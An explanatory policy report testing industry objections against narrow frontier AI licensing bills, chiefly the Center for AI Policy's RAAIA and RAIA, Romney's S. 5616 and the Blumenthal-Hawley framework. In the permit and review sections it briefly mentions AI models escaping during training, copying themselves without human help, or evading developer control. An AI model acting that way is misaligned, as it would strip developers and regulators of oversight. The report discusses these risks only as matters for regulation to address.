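# Testing industry objections against narrow frontier AI licensing bills

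## What frontier AI licensing is and what industry says against it

A frontier AI licensing law bars developers from training or releasing certain AI models until a public authority approves. Governments license new drugs and airliners on the same principle. Since 2023, politicians, advocacy groups and some AI companies have proposed licensing for the most capable models, but as of December 2026 the United States has no such law.

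Industry developed most of its case against licensing in response to broad schemes, or to no particular scheme. Several proposals are narrow. They cover only the largest or most capable models, sort them into tiers with different duties, and let low-risk applicants use a short form. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, drafted two of these as model bills for Congress: the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (RAAIA) and its narrower successor, the Responsible AI Act of 2025 (RAIA). An objection that defeats a broad scheme may not apply to a narrow one, or may apply just as strongly, and the only way to tell is to check the bill's clauses.

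### Licences and the things people confuse with them

A company can normally release a model unless somebody stops it, but under a licensing rule it must first get a licence, which some bills call a permit. RAAIA is a clear example. In *RTFB*, a clause-by-clause review, the blogger thezvi, who is broadly sympathetic to regulation, counts four separate permits for what the bill calls high-concern systems: one each for the hardware, the training run, holding the finished model and deploying it.

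Registration is much weaker, and RAAIA happens to contain that too. The developer of a medium-concern system files a training plan in advance, saying who is training the model, where, and with how much computing power at most. It then goes ahead without waiting for an answer. (It must also test the system every month and stop training if the scores cross a set line.)

California's SB 53, a disclosure law signed in 2025, requires frontier developers to publish the framework they use to manage catastrophic risks. Developers must also say whether they used an outside auditor, but they don't have to hire one, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

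An audit examines a company's conduct, while in a mandatory evaluation independent experts test its model for dangerous abilities and weaknesses. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has proposed annual audits by established audit firms, which would at first check whether a company had followed its own stated process. A company that carefully followed a bad process could pass such an audit. CSIS lists Illinois's SB 315 as the approved state bill that requires third-party evaluation. New York and California both included the requirement in drafts but removed it.

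The instrument closest to a licence is a blocking power, which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked for in June 2026. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that qualified outsiders test every model above a compute threshold, and that the government be able to block a release if the results show unacceptable risk in one of four named areas. The developer does not need the government's approval, so if the agency is slow or short of staff, the release can go ahead, whereas under a licence it would have to wait.

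Washington has a voluntary framework rather than any of these. Under an executive order of June 2026, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may give officials access to a new model for up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. A developer that declines faces no penalty, and officials gain no authority to delay or block anything. However, Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the federal government is a very large customer, so developers may feel some pressure to take part.

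### Compute, frontier models and open weights

Any narrow law has to say which models it covers. Most drafts start with training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Some policy papers incorrectly define FLOP as operations per second, which is a speed. RAAIA's duties begin at 10^24 FLOP. SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set its threshold a hundred times higher, at 10^26.

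Compute appeals to drafters because a developer knows the rough figure before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. But compute is only a proxy for danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. It would almost certainly have fallen below the 10^26 threshold.

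A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. The models that qualify change every few months, so each bill has to define the category. Very few companies make them. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten firms in the United States in 2025, spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on each system.

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how the model behaves. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish them, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can then download the model, run it privately and modify it, and the developer can't recall the copies.

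### OpenAI's call for licensing and what came after

The best-known call for licensing came from inside the industry. In May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away, as Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* reported. The law firm Pillsbury recorded two versions of the idea. One set tiers by the amount of computing, and the other, which Altman thought would work better, set them by what a model can do, such as help to create a new biological agent. The proposal that started the American argument was therefore already narrow. Altman's written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), was softer. In it he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements", which left open registration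 without a licence. Microsoft published a plan the same year that would have licensed both the deployment of powerful models and the data centres that train them.

Two years later, at a Senate hearing in May 2025, Altman and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, were among the executives who urged a hands-off approach, as Lima-Strong (2025) recounts in *Transcript*. Asked how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process like the European Union's would be, Altman answered that it would be "disastrous", according to the transcript at Coconote. GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* called this a striking reversal. His tone had certainly changed a lot, but he was asked about a "heavy-handed" process, so his answer doesn't show what he thought of a light-handed one.

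In 2026 the companies moved partway back toward their earlier position, but their views diverged. By July the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that they agreed on independent testing but disagreed about Washington's role. In September Altman called the voluntary federal review of OpenAI's Astra model a "productive process", according to *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (Axios, 2026). *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei suggested giving government the authority to block training as well as releases, while OpenAI's founders proposed that labs prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. If a public authority judged that proof, the requirement would in effect be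 a licence. Meta rejects the premise of pre-release review. Because the industry no longer has one position, it matters who is making each objection.

### Seven objections and who makes them

The most prominent advocate of the complaint about start-ups is David Sacks, a venture capitalist rather than an AI developer, who was a White House AI adviser and now co-chairs the president's science and technology council. He argues first that compliance costs are fixed, so a large company with one model family can absorb them but a small firm with many custom models cannot. He calls the result "regulatory capture". Second, he argues that as computing gets cheaper, a law with a compute threshold will "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is already about 100 times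 below today's leading models, according to figures in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. The policy scholar Dean Ball makes the same point more calmly in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where he expects a threshold set at today's frontier to end up covering smaller firms that may be unable to comply.

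Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, makes the clearest case against delay. As Pielemeier and colleagues summarise his position, he argues that holding back a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. Models age quickly, which strengthens the argument. If a model leads the field for only a few months, a one-month wait uses up a good part of its commercial life. A draft of the June executive order gave officials longer than 30 days, and companies reportedly feared that the longer window would hold up products or keep them from sharing models with allied countries that run their own safety tests (The Washington Times, 2026).

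The most careful version of the objection that testing is too immature comes from Amodei, who thinks it no longer applies. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a binding law would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Others don't think the measurement problem is solved. In 2025, the policy scholars Ball and Ramakrishnan described great uncertainty about how to measure dangerous properties, or even which ones should cause alarm. The independent analyst Ben Lorica, who is cautious about new regulation in general, discusses proposals to evaluate internal models before labs use them to build successors in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026). He asks who sets the criteria and who decides that a model is safe enough. A licensing agency needs a pass mark, and if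 no known score predicts harm, it will refuse safe models and approve dangerous ones, giving the public false reassurance.

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank friendly to industry, called RAAIA the most authoritarian technology bill they had seen in their policy career. Chilson objected to the discretion it gives officials, especially in a section on rulemaking that Chilson read as an attempt to escape checks by Congress and the courts. thezvi, who reports the remark and mostly defends the bill, objects more specifically that it lists the applicant's "reputation" among the factors for scoring an application, so a developer could meet every written requirement and still be denied the permit. thezvi suggests that an administration could use this against Elon Musk, or against newcomers generally. Google wants certification instead of a discretionary power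 to block.

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the same bill "abjectly unconstitutional" as a system of prior restraint. Prior restraint means that the government forbids expression in advance instead of punishing unlawful expression afterwards, and American courts treat it with deep suspicion. Duffield didn't spell out the argument in his one-sentence statement. A full version would be that software and model weights are a form of expression, that publishing them is therefore speech, and that requiring an official's approval before publication is censorship, however good the official's reasons.

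One objection is that licensing would amount to a ban on open-weight models. Ball argues that developers of open models often cannot monitor use, and cannot guarantee other safeguards because anyone with the weights can remove those safeguards, frequently with very little computing. He judged in 2025 that the benefits of such models at the frontier probably outweighed their added risks. If a licence required monitoring, traceability and a way to shut the model down, no open developer could qualify, and the legislature would have outlawed open-weight release without voting to do so. Not all supporters of licensing deny this. thezvi reckons that an open-weight model would fail five of RAAIA's eight deployment considerations, and concludes that high-concern models with open weights would have to be illegal.

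In 2025, when OpenAI was speaking as a company with products to sell abroad, Altman's reason was foreign competition. The argument in the Coconote transcript is that a leading model needs computing power, algorithms and data together, and that America influences the world by having the technology people most want. An approval process that slows American developers does not slow developers elsewhere. Foreign users then adopt the rival's model, and the world gets the same risks with less American say over them. This is partly the delay objection again, but it adds a claim about what rivals will do with the time, which needs its own evidence.

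### How to test an objection

Most of these statements are short, and several concern one particular draft. Sacks, for instance, was attacking Anthropic's plans, which rest on testing and blocking and not on a licence. To find out what each objection does to a narrow licensing bill, four steps are enough:

1. State what the objection assumes about the law. "Start-ups can't afford it" assumes that the law covers start-ups.
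2. Find the clause that confirms or denies the assumption. A definition, a threshold, a deadline or an exemption will usually do it.
3. Ask whether the objection still holds once that clause is in view. It may hold for fewer people, or for a different reason.
4. Ask whether it hits the alternatives equally. If mandatory evaluation costs a developer as much as a licence would, the cost is a reason to do neither, but it is no reason to prefer evaluation.

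People skip the last step most often, perhaps because objectors rarely name the alternative they have in mind. Sacks is an exception. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that product liability should discipline AI companies, rather than an approval regime. This gives the comparison a specific alternative to licensing.

An objection can receive one of four verdicts. A narrow design has *answered* an objection if its clauses remove the situation the objection describes. It has *reduced* the objection if the harm remains but is smaller or falls on fewer people. The objection is *unaffected* if narrowness makes no difference to it, as when the complaint is about having to ask permission at all. It is *worsened* if the narrowing itself adds to the harm. For example, a fast track for low-risk systems worsens an objection to official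 discretion, because an official must decide who counts as low-risk. Verdicts depend on a bill's clauses, so the same objection can get different verdicts under different bills.

The objection that licensing would cover university labs assumes that the law applies to anyone who trains an AI model, whatever its size. Under RAAIA, a system that used less than 10^24 FLOP in its final training run is initially classed as low-concern, and low-concern systems carry no restrictions. A data-centre chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 80 years to reach that threshold, and a thousand such chips would need about a month. Most university labs will never come near it, so the objection doesn't hold for them.

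A few well-funded academic groups could rent a thousand chips for a month. A lab that did so would have to register its training plan and run the monthly tests, but it wouldn't need a permit unless its system reached the high-concern tier. A lab that modifies somebody else's high-concern model would face a heavier burden, because it would need a new permit after each substantial change. thezvi notes that research is exempt from application fees, which weakens the objection for these labs, though they would still have to apply and wait.

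How licensing compares with the alternatives depends on which alternative the objector prefers. A disclosure law with the same 10^24 compute threshold would cover the same few labs but require less of them, since they could publish their documents and continue working. Liability has no compute threshold unless a legislature adds one, so in principle it could apply to even the smallest lab in the country, but only after the lab's model has hurt someone.

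## The Center for AI Policy's model bills of 2024 and 2025

RAAIA is a model bill, a full statutory text written in the hope that somebody in Congress would introduce it. The Center for AI Policy first posted it in March 2024 on its *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) page, where it tied the bill to one part of a 284-page action plan by the firm Gladstone AI. The Center formally launched the bill on 9 April. In the Center's *Release* (2024), executive director Jason Green-Lowe argued that private AI companies lack the right incentives to deal with catastrophic risk fully by themselves. On an introductory web page, *Model Legislation* (2024), the Center invited congressional offices to use "part or all" of the draft and offered to help adapt it.

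The following description of RAAIA's clauses is based on thezvi's April 2024 reading of the draft, not on the statutory text. thezvi skipped parts that looked like boilerplate and sometimes relied on Google's Gemini model to interpret a clause.

### Which tier a model falls into

Under RAAIA, a company that wants to train a new general-purpose model must first work out which of four tiers the model belongs to. The bill defines the tiers by how dangerous a system could be, and uses a compute figure as a starting test for the two lowest.

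A low-concern system has no capabilities likely to pose "major security risks". Every system below the 10^24 FLOP threshold starts in this tier, with no duties attached.

A medium-concern system has a small chance of acquiring at least one dangerous capability. The bill's example is a system that is somewhat more powerful or harder to control than its developer expected, and so speeds up the development of bioweapons, cyberattacks or fully autonomous agents. Initially, this tier includes every system at or above 10^24 FLOP that doesn't qualify for a higher tier. Even in 2024, thezvi thought that threshold was too low.

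A system is high-concern if it has at least one capability that could pose major security risks, or if its capabilities are at or very near the frontier, where the drafters assume that nobody fully understands the threat yet. The best general-purpose model in the world would therefore always be high-concern, even if every known test showed it to be harmless. A model that qualified only because it was near the frontier could stop qualifying a year later as the field advanced. The definition, as thezvi quotes it, has no compute figure, so our company would have to judge the abilities of a model that it hasn't built.

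The top tier, for extremely high-concern systems, is mostly blank. The new agency would have 12 months to define it and 30 months to write the rules for deployment. The bill does list what the agency should consider:

- whether the system's architecture is fundamentally safe
- whether its developers have mathematical proofs that it is robustly aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people intend
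- whether it is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction
- whether it is inherently unable to copy itself and spread without human help
- whether it is inherently unable to speed up science or engineering enough to threaten national security

thezvi's answer to all five, for any system powerful enough to be in this tier, was no (with a small reservation about future proof techniques). If that's right, the tier is a ban that lasts until safety research improves a great deal. Where the ban would start is unknown, because the drafters left the definition to the agency.

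A grandfather clause exempts existing systems. The agency's head would have to review the high-concern thresholds by 1 September each year and fix any that were inadequate. thezvi would have also required the agency to drop thresholds that no longer served a purpose.

### The tripwire for medium-concern systems

The training plan that a company registers for a medium-concern model must state, among other things, the system's purpose and its final scores on benchmarks that the agency selects. thezvi found it odd to ask for scores before training begins, but the drafters presumably wanted a forecast.

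If a system reaches 80% on any listed benchmark in a monthly test, the company must stop training and report the result. The system is then classed as high-concern and needs permits.

This makes the registration route more burdensome than it first looks. A company can start a run lawfully and discover halfway through that it needs a permit. Its chips then sit idle or move to other work while officials consider the application. A company that expected to cross the 80% threshold would do better to apply for a permit before starting.

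The rule also gives developers a reason to make a model look worse than it is. The drafters anticipated this and made it a crime to sabotage a benchmark score to attract less scrutiny. They classed it as a misdemeanour, but thezvi considered it equivalent to lying on an application and thought it had to be a felony.

### Four permits for a high-concern system

A high-concern system needs separate permission for each stage of its life. Each permit is narrow, and a company that changes its plans may have to apply again.

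| Permit | What it covers | What forces a new application | What officials look at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One specific collection of computing hardware | A substantial change or addition to the hardware | Checks on customers, cybersecurity, protection against physical theft |
| Training | One system with a declared set of features | Features that the original application left out | Intended capabilities and why they are safe, compute budget and schedule, plans for surprises |
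| Model weights | Possession of one set of weights | A different set of weights | Identity of customers, protection against theft, limits on access, how dangerous the weights are |
| Deployment | The final version of a model, for a specific set of users | A substantial change to the model or to its user base | Evidence of alignment, traceability, monitoring and shutdown, catastrophic risks |

The hardware permit applies to the machines, so a company that trained its next model on an unchanged cluster would presumably need only the other three permits.

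The training permit has the most demanding application. The company must state the most it expects the system to be able to do and offer "a theory predicting" how its capabilities will develop. It also needs a plan in case the theory is wrong, which could include halting the run and telling the government. Officials would review how the company would detect intruders, who would receive what information as training went on, and how the company would stop the model from escaping during training. thezvi was impressed that the drafters had included that last item.

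It is less clear what counts as a new feature. When thezvi consulted Gemini on this clause, its guess was that customised chatbots built on top of a model would count, that even a button for clearing the chat history might, and that improvements in the model's speed or efficiency would not. thezvi considers such improvements more relevant to safety. Gemini's guess is weak evidence of how an agency would apply the clause. Still, if a careful reader with an AI assistant couldn't tell what counts, a company's lawyers would have trouble too, and would probably submit more applications than the drafters intended.

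To deploy a model, the company must show that the model is robustly aligned under plausible conditions and that the company can trace how people use it, monitor it, and shut it down. Officials would also weigh whether the model could help build more capable AI, or survive and replicate on its own. The requirements also include a plan to prevent use in places that lack adequate AI safety laws. thezvi worried that this would shut out ordinary users in those countries, even when the developer had taken good precautions. A developer that publishes its model's weights could meet few of these requirements.

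thezvi suggested that the user-base trigger would make sense if developers could choose between a broad permit and a narrow one with looser standards, for research use, for example. Otherwise, the trigger could be a nuisance, because a company might have to return to the agency whenever its product attracted a new group of customers.

### How an application is decided

RAAIA would create a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The president would appoint its head, subject to Senate confirmation. Senior staff could not own AI-related stocks or have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving. To offset these restrictions, the agency could hire faster than usual and pay 150% of base pay in many posts. But the ban on recent lab employees would still exclude most of the people who best understand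 frontier training runs from senior jobs, because they have recently worked on them. thezvi feared revolving doors but suspected that the restrictions were too harsh.

The agency would score each application. The drafters named the factors and left it to the agency to decide how to score them and how good an application had to be. It would update the criteria at least once a year. Apart from the plans specific to each permit, the factors include:

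- the applicant's plan for insuring against harm or otherwise reducing the risk
- its plan for detecting and reporting incidents
- its record in forecasting what its systems will be able to do
- its resources, abilities and reputation, and its willingness to carry out its plans

The agency could also require precautions such as outside audits, tests in which hired experts try to break into the system, limits on computing, or watermarks on the model's output. It would have to justify leaving out any listed precaution, so an official who wants to avoid that work will require them all. The agency could also make insurance compulsory, which thezvi welcomed.

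thezvi liked the lists of considerations much more than the idea of scoring them. A company could gather expensive chips and staff, push its score as high as it could, and still not know what score was enough. thezvi wanted more of the items written as hard requirements. This seems right for theft protection or a compute budget, since an official can check either against a written standard. It's harder to see how to do it for "robustly aligned", and a lab that wanted to get around a written standard would look for its gaps. thezvi concedes this. Rules that officials must apply mechanically have to be stricter to stop such a lab, while rules that leave room for judgement also leave room for favouritism.

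Three people, picked at random from a pool of "AI Judges" (a name thezvi suggested changing), decide each application with help from private technical evaluators. They can approve it, refuse it, attach conditions or ask for revisions. They should evaluate it within 60 days, but the draft openly acknowledges that the agency may lack the capacity to meet that target. thezvi, with the American immigration system in mind, thought the drafters were too relaxed about this.

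Random selection makes it hard for a company to cultivate a friendly judge. It also means two similar applications may get different answers, and a company might resubmit a rejected application hoping for a more lenient panel. thezvi saw no easy way to avoid this.

An applicant that loses can appeal to a board with fixed membership, which may reconsider the whole case from scratch, and then to the courts. thezvi thought this was backwards. Criminal courts give defendants extra chances because the worst error there is convicting an innocent person. In licensing dangerous AI, the worst error is approving the wrong model, yet the developer gets several chances at approval. Jules Robins, the only person who answered thezvi's public request for other readers, noted that a second official inside the agency would have legal standing to challenge its head for not being cautious enough, which partly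 offsets this problem. Robins also thought that confidentiality rules could stop the agency's public-interest deputy from acting.

A reader of the review on the forum LessWrong, where it appeared as *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill*, proposed that technical experts decide whether to approve a model and that judges step in only to make sure the process was fair. The change is appealing because RAAIA, at least in the first round, gives the same kind of panel both the scientific question of whether a model can help to make a bioweapon and the legal question of whether officials treated a company fairly.

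Applicants would pay a fee, but the draft doesn't set the amount. It exempts research, open-source and fast-track applications, and provides for some support for small businesses. thezvi thought any fee large enough to matter would be outrageous. For a company training a frontier model, the preparation and the waiting would almost certainly cost more than the fee.

### The two-page form

RAAIA also has a fast track, with an application form of less than two pages. Its list of suitable uses covers self-driving cars, navigation, recommendation engines, fraud detection, weather forecasting, mineral exploration, economic forecasting, search engines and image generators.

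Most systems of these kinds would never need the form. A typical fraud detector uses far less than 10^24 FLOP, so it is already low-concern and free of duties. The fast track matters for specialised systems big or capable enough to need a permit, and for companies that adapt someone else's high-concern model to a narrow job. thezvi guessed that the fast track was mainly meant for small adaptation jobs. If so, the form could spare many ordinary businesses a lot of paperwork. They would still have to ask for permission, however, and thezvi mentions no shorter deadline for the answer.

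The list sorts systems by their intended use, but thezvi objected that danger depends on capabilities. A frontier model tuned to recommend films may keep most of its other abilities. Robins gave a harder case, in which a developer trains an extremely capable system and truthfully calls it an economic forecaster, because the best way to predict supply and demand might be to model the future of the whole world. thezvi had also considered this loophole but wasn't sure it would give a developer much relief. The drafters could reduce the problem by making the short form depend on a capability test as well as a stated use, though the form would then be harder to keep under two pages.

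### Penalties, lawsuits and emergencies

Besides requiring permits, RAAIA would give developers a duty of care to the public and let both the government and private citizens sue them. Except for honest errors, liability would be strict, meaning that a claimant wouldn't have to prove carelessness. A court could make any one of several responsible parties pay for the whole harm, and could add punitive damages. A developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that its model was open source or that nobody could have foreseen the model's misbehaviour. thezvi supported liability in principle but thought the draft probably went too far.

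Training a model after the agency had refused a permit would be a felony, with 10 to 25 years in prison. So would knowingly breaking the conditions of a permit, lying on an application or ignoring an emergency order. Using or improving a frontier model without ever applying would be only a misdemeanour, with six months to a year. thezvi pointed out that this creates a bad incentive, because a developer who expects a refusal risks much less by not applying.

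The bill would let the president declare an AI emergency for up to a year, and Congress would have to approve any extension. During the emergency, the government could suspend permits, seize model weights or halt all frontier development. The bill also protects whistleblowers and sets up tracking of high-performance AI hardware. Its unusual clauses on rule-making, court review and severability drew some of the angriest criticism.

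thezvi's overall verdict was that the bill was forceful, flawed and thoughtful. An acquaintance of thezvi's who works on other political causes found it professionally drafted, and objected mainly to the new agency. An existing one, this person thought, would cope better with the logistics and enforcement. A LessWrong commenter was much less impressed and counted at least 50 or so measures with no precedent in federal legislation. Any one of them might be a good idea, the commenter argued, but a law that tries them all at once has too many ways to fail.

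### What the 2025 bill changed

The Center for AI Policy (2025) released the successor, RAIA, on 29 April 2025. In an appeal for donations the following month, Green-Lowe described it as more Republican-friendly, with more work for private auditors and less for bureaucrats and administrative lawyers.

The first change was a narrower scope. RAIA exempts narrow AI with limited applications and developers who spend less than $1 billion on training. A weather-forecasting company that would have filled in RAAIA's two-page form or registered a training plan would not need a permit under RAIA. The Center doesn't specify in the release whether the $1 billion refers to one training run or to a developer's total spending on training. The difference matters because some frontier models of the time cost only hundreds of millions of dollars.

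RAIA also changed who checks a model's safeguards. Before a covered developer can deploy a model, independent auditors must certify that its safeguards are good enough to prevent a catastrophe. A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, then reviews the audit and can demand more safeguards before it issues a deployment permit.

Green-Lowe based the case for this design on the weak position of outside evaluators. No federal law required companies to hire them, so companies could limit what they saw. Green-Lowe wrote that most evaluators worked on preview versions without the full abilities of the finished product, and often in a hurry. If the law requires an audit, and a government office can refuse a permit when the audit is poor, the auditor can insist on proper access and speak freely about problems. This argument is convincing on access but less so on independence, which depends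 heavily on who picks and pays the auditor. The Center's release does not specify who would do either.

Although private firms do most of the examining, RAIA is a licensing bill because the developer needs a permit before deployment. In the appeal, Green-Lowe says the office could "block" deployment, which makes the bill sound like the blocking power that Amodei later asked for.

RAIA seems to have dropped controls on training. Both the release and the appeal describe permits or blocking at deployment, and neither mentions a permit to train a model or to hold its weights. A company could therefore have a dangerous model, and its staff could perhaps use it, before any auditor had to approve it. Under RAAIA, developers would have faced questions about escape risks before the training run began. At that stage, RAIA relies instead on security standards for data centres and on emergency powers.

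These other provisions survived in a milder form. The largest data centres would have to meet minimum cybersecurity standards and check who their customers are. Wholesalers that sell at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter would have to report it, so the bill reaches some companies that don't develop AI at all. Green-Lowe wanted the information partly so that a future government could pause AI development if it decided to, although the Center wasn't asking for a pause. On liability, RAIA lets groups of people sue only if an AI disaster has caused them at least $1 billion in tangible damage. (This is separate from the $1 billion of training spending that brings a developer under the bill.)

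The table sets thezvi's account of RAAIA beside what the Center for AI Policy and Green-Lowe published about RAIA.

| | RAAIA (2024) | RAIA (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration | Frontier AI Administration |
| Where duties for developers begin | 10^24 FLOP in the final training run | $1 billion in spending on training |
| Tiers | Four, by level of concern | One covered class, the largest general-purpose systems |
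| Narrow AI | Short form for listed uses | Exempt |
| Acts that need a permit | Acquiring hardware, training, holding weights and deploying, for high-concern systems | Deploying |
| Who examines the application | Three randomly chosen judges, with private evaluators to help | Independent auditors, then the agency |
| Outside audit | At the agency's discretion | Compulsory |
| Hardware | A permit for each collection, and tracking of high-performance chips | Security and customer checks at the largest data centres, and reports of large chip sales |
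| Private lawsuits | Broad right to sue | Only for groups with at least $1 billion in tangible damage |
| Emergency powers | President may act for up to a year without Congress | Set procedures, with compensation for innocent parties |

The 2025 bill, RAIA, is narrower than the 2024 draft, RAAIA, on almost every row. An objection to four permits, or to registering a medium-sized training run, is strong against RAAIA but has very little force against RAIA. RAIA is stricter on audits, because it requires every covered developer to obtain one, while RAAIA let the agency decide case by case.

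Green-Lowe argued that mandatory audits would catch many of the flaws most likely to cause an accidental catastrophe within a few years, but couldn't guarantee safety or permanently stop developers from deploying superintelligence. The Center had chosen audits partly because Congress would listen. When its staff raised a ban or a pause, congressional aides gave them blank stares and a short meeting, but the aides invited them back when they raised audits.

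### What became of the bills and the Center

Congress enacted neither bill. RAAIA had no congressional sponsor when the Center launched it, according to a Politico Pro report quoted in the LessWrong post *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Green-Lowe reported that the Center held 406 meetings with Congress in under two years and that on three occasions a congressional office accepted the Center's edits to the office's own AI bill, though those bills failed too.

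By May 2025 the Center was nearly out of money, with about $150,000 in cash and a need for about $133,000 a month. Green-Lowe wrote that funding had fallen by more than half since the year before, and that donors had offered no specific criticism of the Center's work. Soon afterwards Jakub Kraus announced in *AI Policy Weekly #77*, the Center's last regular newsletter, that the Center was closing for the foreseeable future.

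Kraus reported that in the Center's final normal week, the policy analyst Claudia Wilson finished estimating the model legislation's combined cost to government and industry. That figure would help settle several arguments about licensing, but the newsletter doesn't include it.

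## Licensing and blocking bills in Congress, 2023 to 2026

While the Center for AI Policy was looking for sponsors, members of Congress were writing their own proposals. Five of these proposals (a one-page framework, three bills and a discussion draft) would have made the release of a frontier model depend in some way on the federal government, but Congress has passed none of them.

Five questions apply to each text: which models and developers it covers, which act needs approval, who decides, by what standard and deadline, and what happens if the authority never answers.

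The quickest way to tell a licence from a blocking power is to check what happens if the agency doesn't respond. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses both. A company can't sell a new drug until the agency approves it, so if the agency doesn't respond, the drug stays off the market. To start testing the drug on people, the company files a plan and waits 30 days. If the agency hasn't objected by then, the trial can go ahead.

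### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework of 2023

Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, led the Senate subcommittee that heard Sam Altman call for a licensing agency in May 2023. That September they published a one-page framework for a law whose first item was a licensing regime under an independent oversight body.

The framework covers companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and companies whose models serve high-risk purposes, such as facial recognition. The second group is so wide that a ten-person firm selling face-matching software to shops would need a licence, however little computing power it used. Much of the industry's case about start-ups and ordinary software applies well to this framework but less well to the later bills, because they dropped the second group.

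The framework would license the company more than the model. To hold a licence, a developer would have to register information about its models and run programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The licence would resemble a bank charter more than a drug approval, and a licensed company could presumably release its next model without applying again. The oversight body could audit applicants, and its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules.

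The one-page framework has no compute threshold, pass mark or deadline, and it doesn't specify what happens if the oversight body fails to answer an application. It shows what two influential senators wanted, but a developer couldn't use it to tell whether a particular release would be lawful.

### Romney's review office

Mitt Romney, a Republican from Utah, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) in the U.S. Senate on 19 December 2024. One other Republican, two Democrats and an independent co-sponsored it. The bill had no time to advance because that Congress ended two weeks later, when Romney also retired. But it is detailed enough that a reader can trace how a model would move through the process it sets out.

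A model is covered if its training takes more than 10^26 operations, users in the United States have access to it, and it is either general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. The last condition would exclude a giant weather model but not an equally large model for designing proteins.

A data centre that just meets the bill's definition of a large one can in theory perform 10^20 operations a second, so at full speed it would reach the model threshold in about 12 days. In practice, training runs get well below full speed, so a month is more realistic. According to figures in EconoTimes, the leading models of late 2026 are already about ten times over the threshold.

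Romney's bill defines a developer to include anyone who fine-tunes a covered model, which means training it further to adapt it. Read literally, this definition covers a start-up that downloads a large open-weight model and adjusts it for law firms. The drafters may not have intended this, since the bill also states that new requirements should not bar new entrants.

The threshold would also be slow to change. At least every two years, the Commerce Secretary would send Congress any recommended changes to the definition, based on what models can do. Congress would then have to pass them. (RAAIA gave that job to the agency.)

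A new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department would run the process. Its head would need a background in national security and Senate confirmation, and could hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil-service rules. Eight other agencies and offices, including the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency, would each lend it at least one employee for a year or more. A release would go through these steps:

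1. The developer tests its own model with an evaluation that the office has designed, and sends in the results.
2. After the developer gives notice that it wants to deploy, the office may open a review. It may also leave the model alone.
3. If the office opens a review, it has 90 days from accepting the notice to finish. It scores the developer's results against a standard rubric and can ask for more material.
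4. Within five days of finishing, the office tells the developer the outcome. It can prohibit deployment if it finds that the model poses insufficiently mitigated risks to national security.
5. A developer that receives a prohibition also receives an explanation. It can ask for another review, which gets priority and a new 90-day limit, or it can appeal to the Commerce Secretary, who also has 90 days.

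The bill sets a narrower standard than any of the other texts. The office can consider only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and cannot require this evaluation for anything else. A model that tended to escape its developer's control would pass unless that tendency posed one of those risks.

To measure the risks, the office would set a baseline for what a person could do to create such a threat without access to any covered frontier model. The model's evaluation must measure how much it adds to that baseline. Because the baseline excludes all covered models, a developer could not argue that a rival's frontier model already gives the same help. However, the baseline includes models below the compute threshold. As these smaller models improve, the baseline rises and the same frontier model appears to add less danger, so the test would get easier to pass without anyone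 deciding to relax it.

Under the review clauses of S. 5616, the office can prohibit a model only after making a finding and notifying the developer, so a model is not prohibited if the office never opens a review. The clauses are less clear about late reviews. They set no consequence for missing the 90-day limit, and the five-day period for notifying the developer begins only when the office has finished its review, so a prohibition on day 120 looks possible. Still, the bill gives the office the power to block a model and requires the developer to run evaluation tests, but it doesn't require the developer to get approval.

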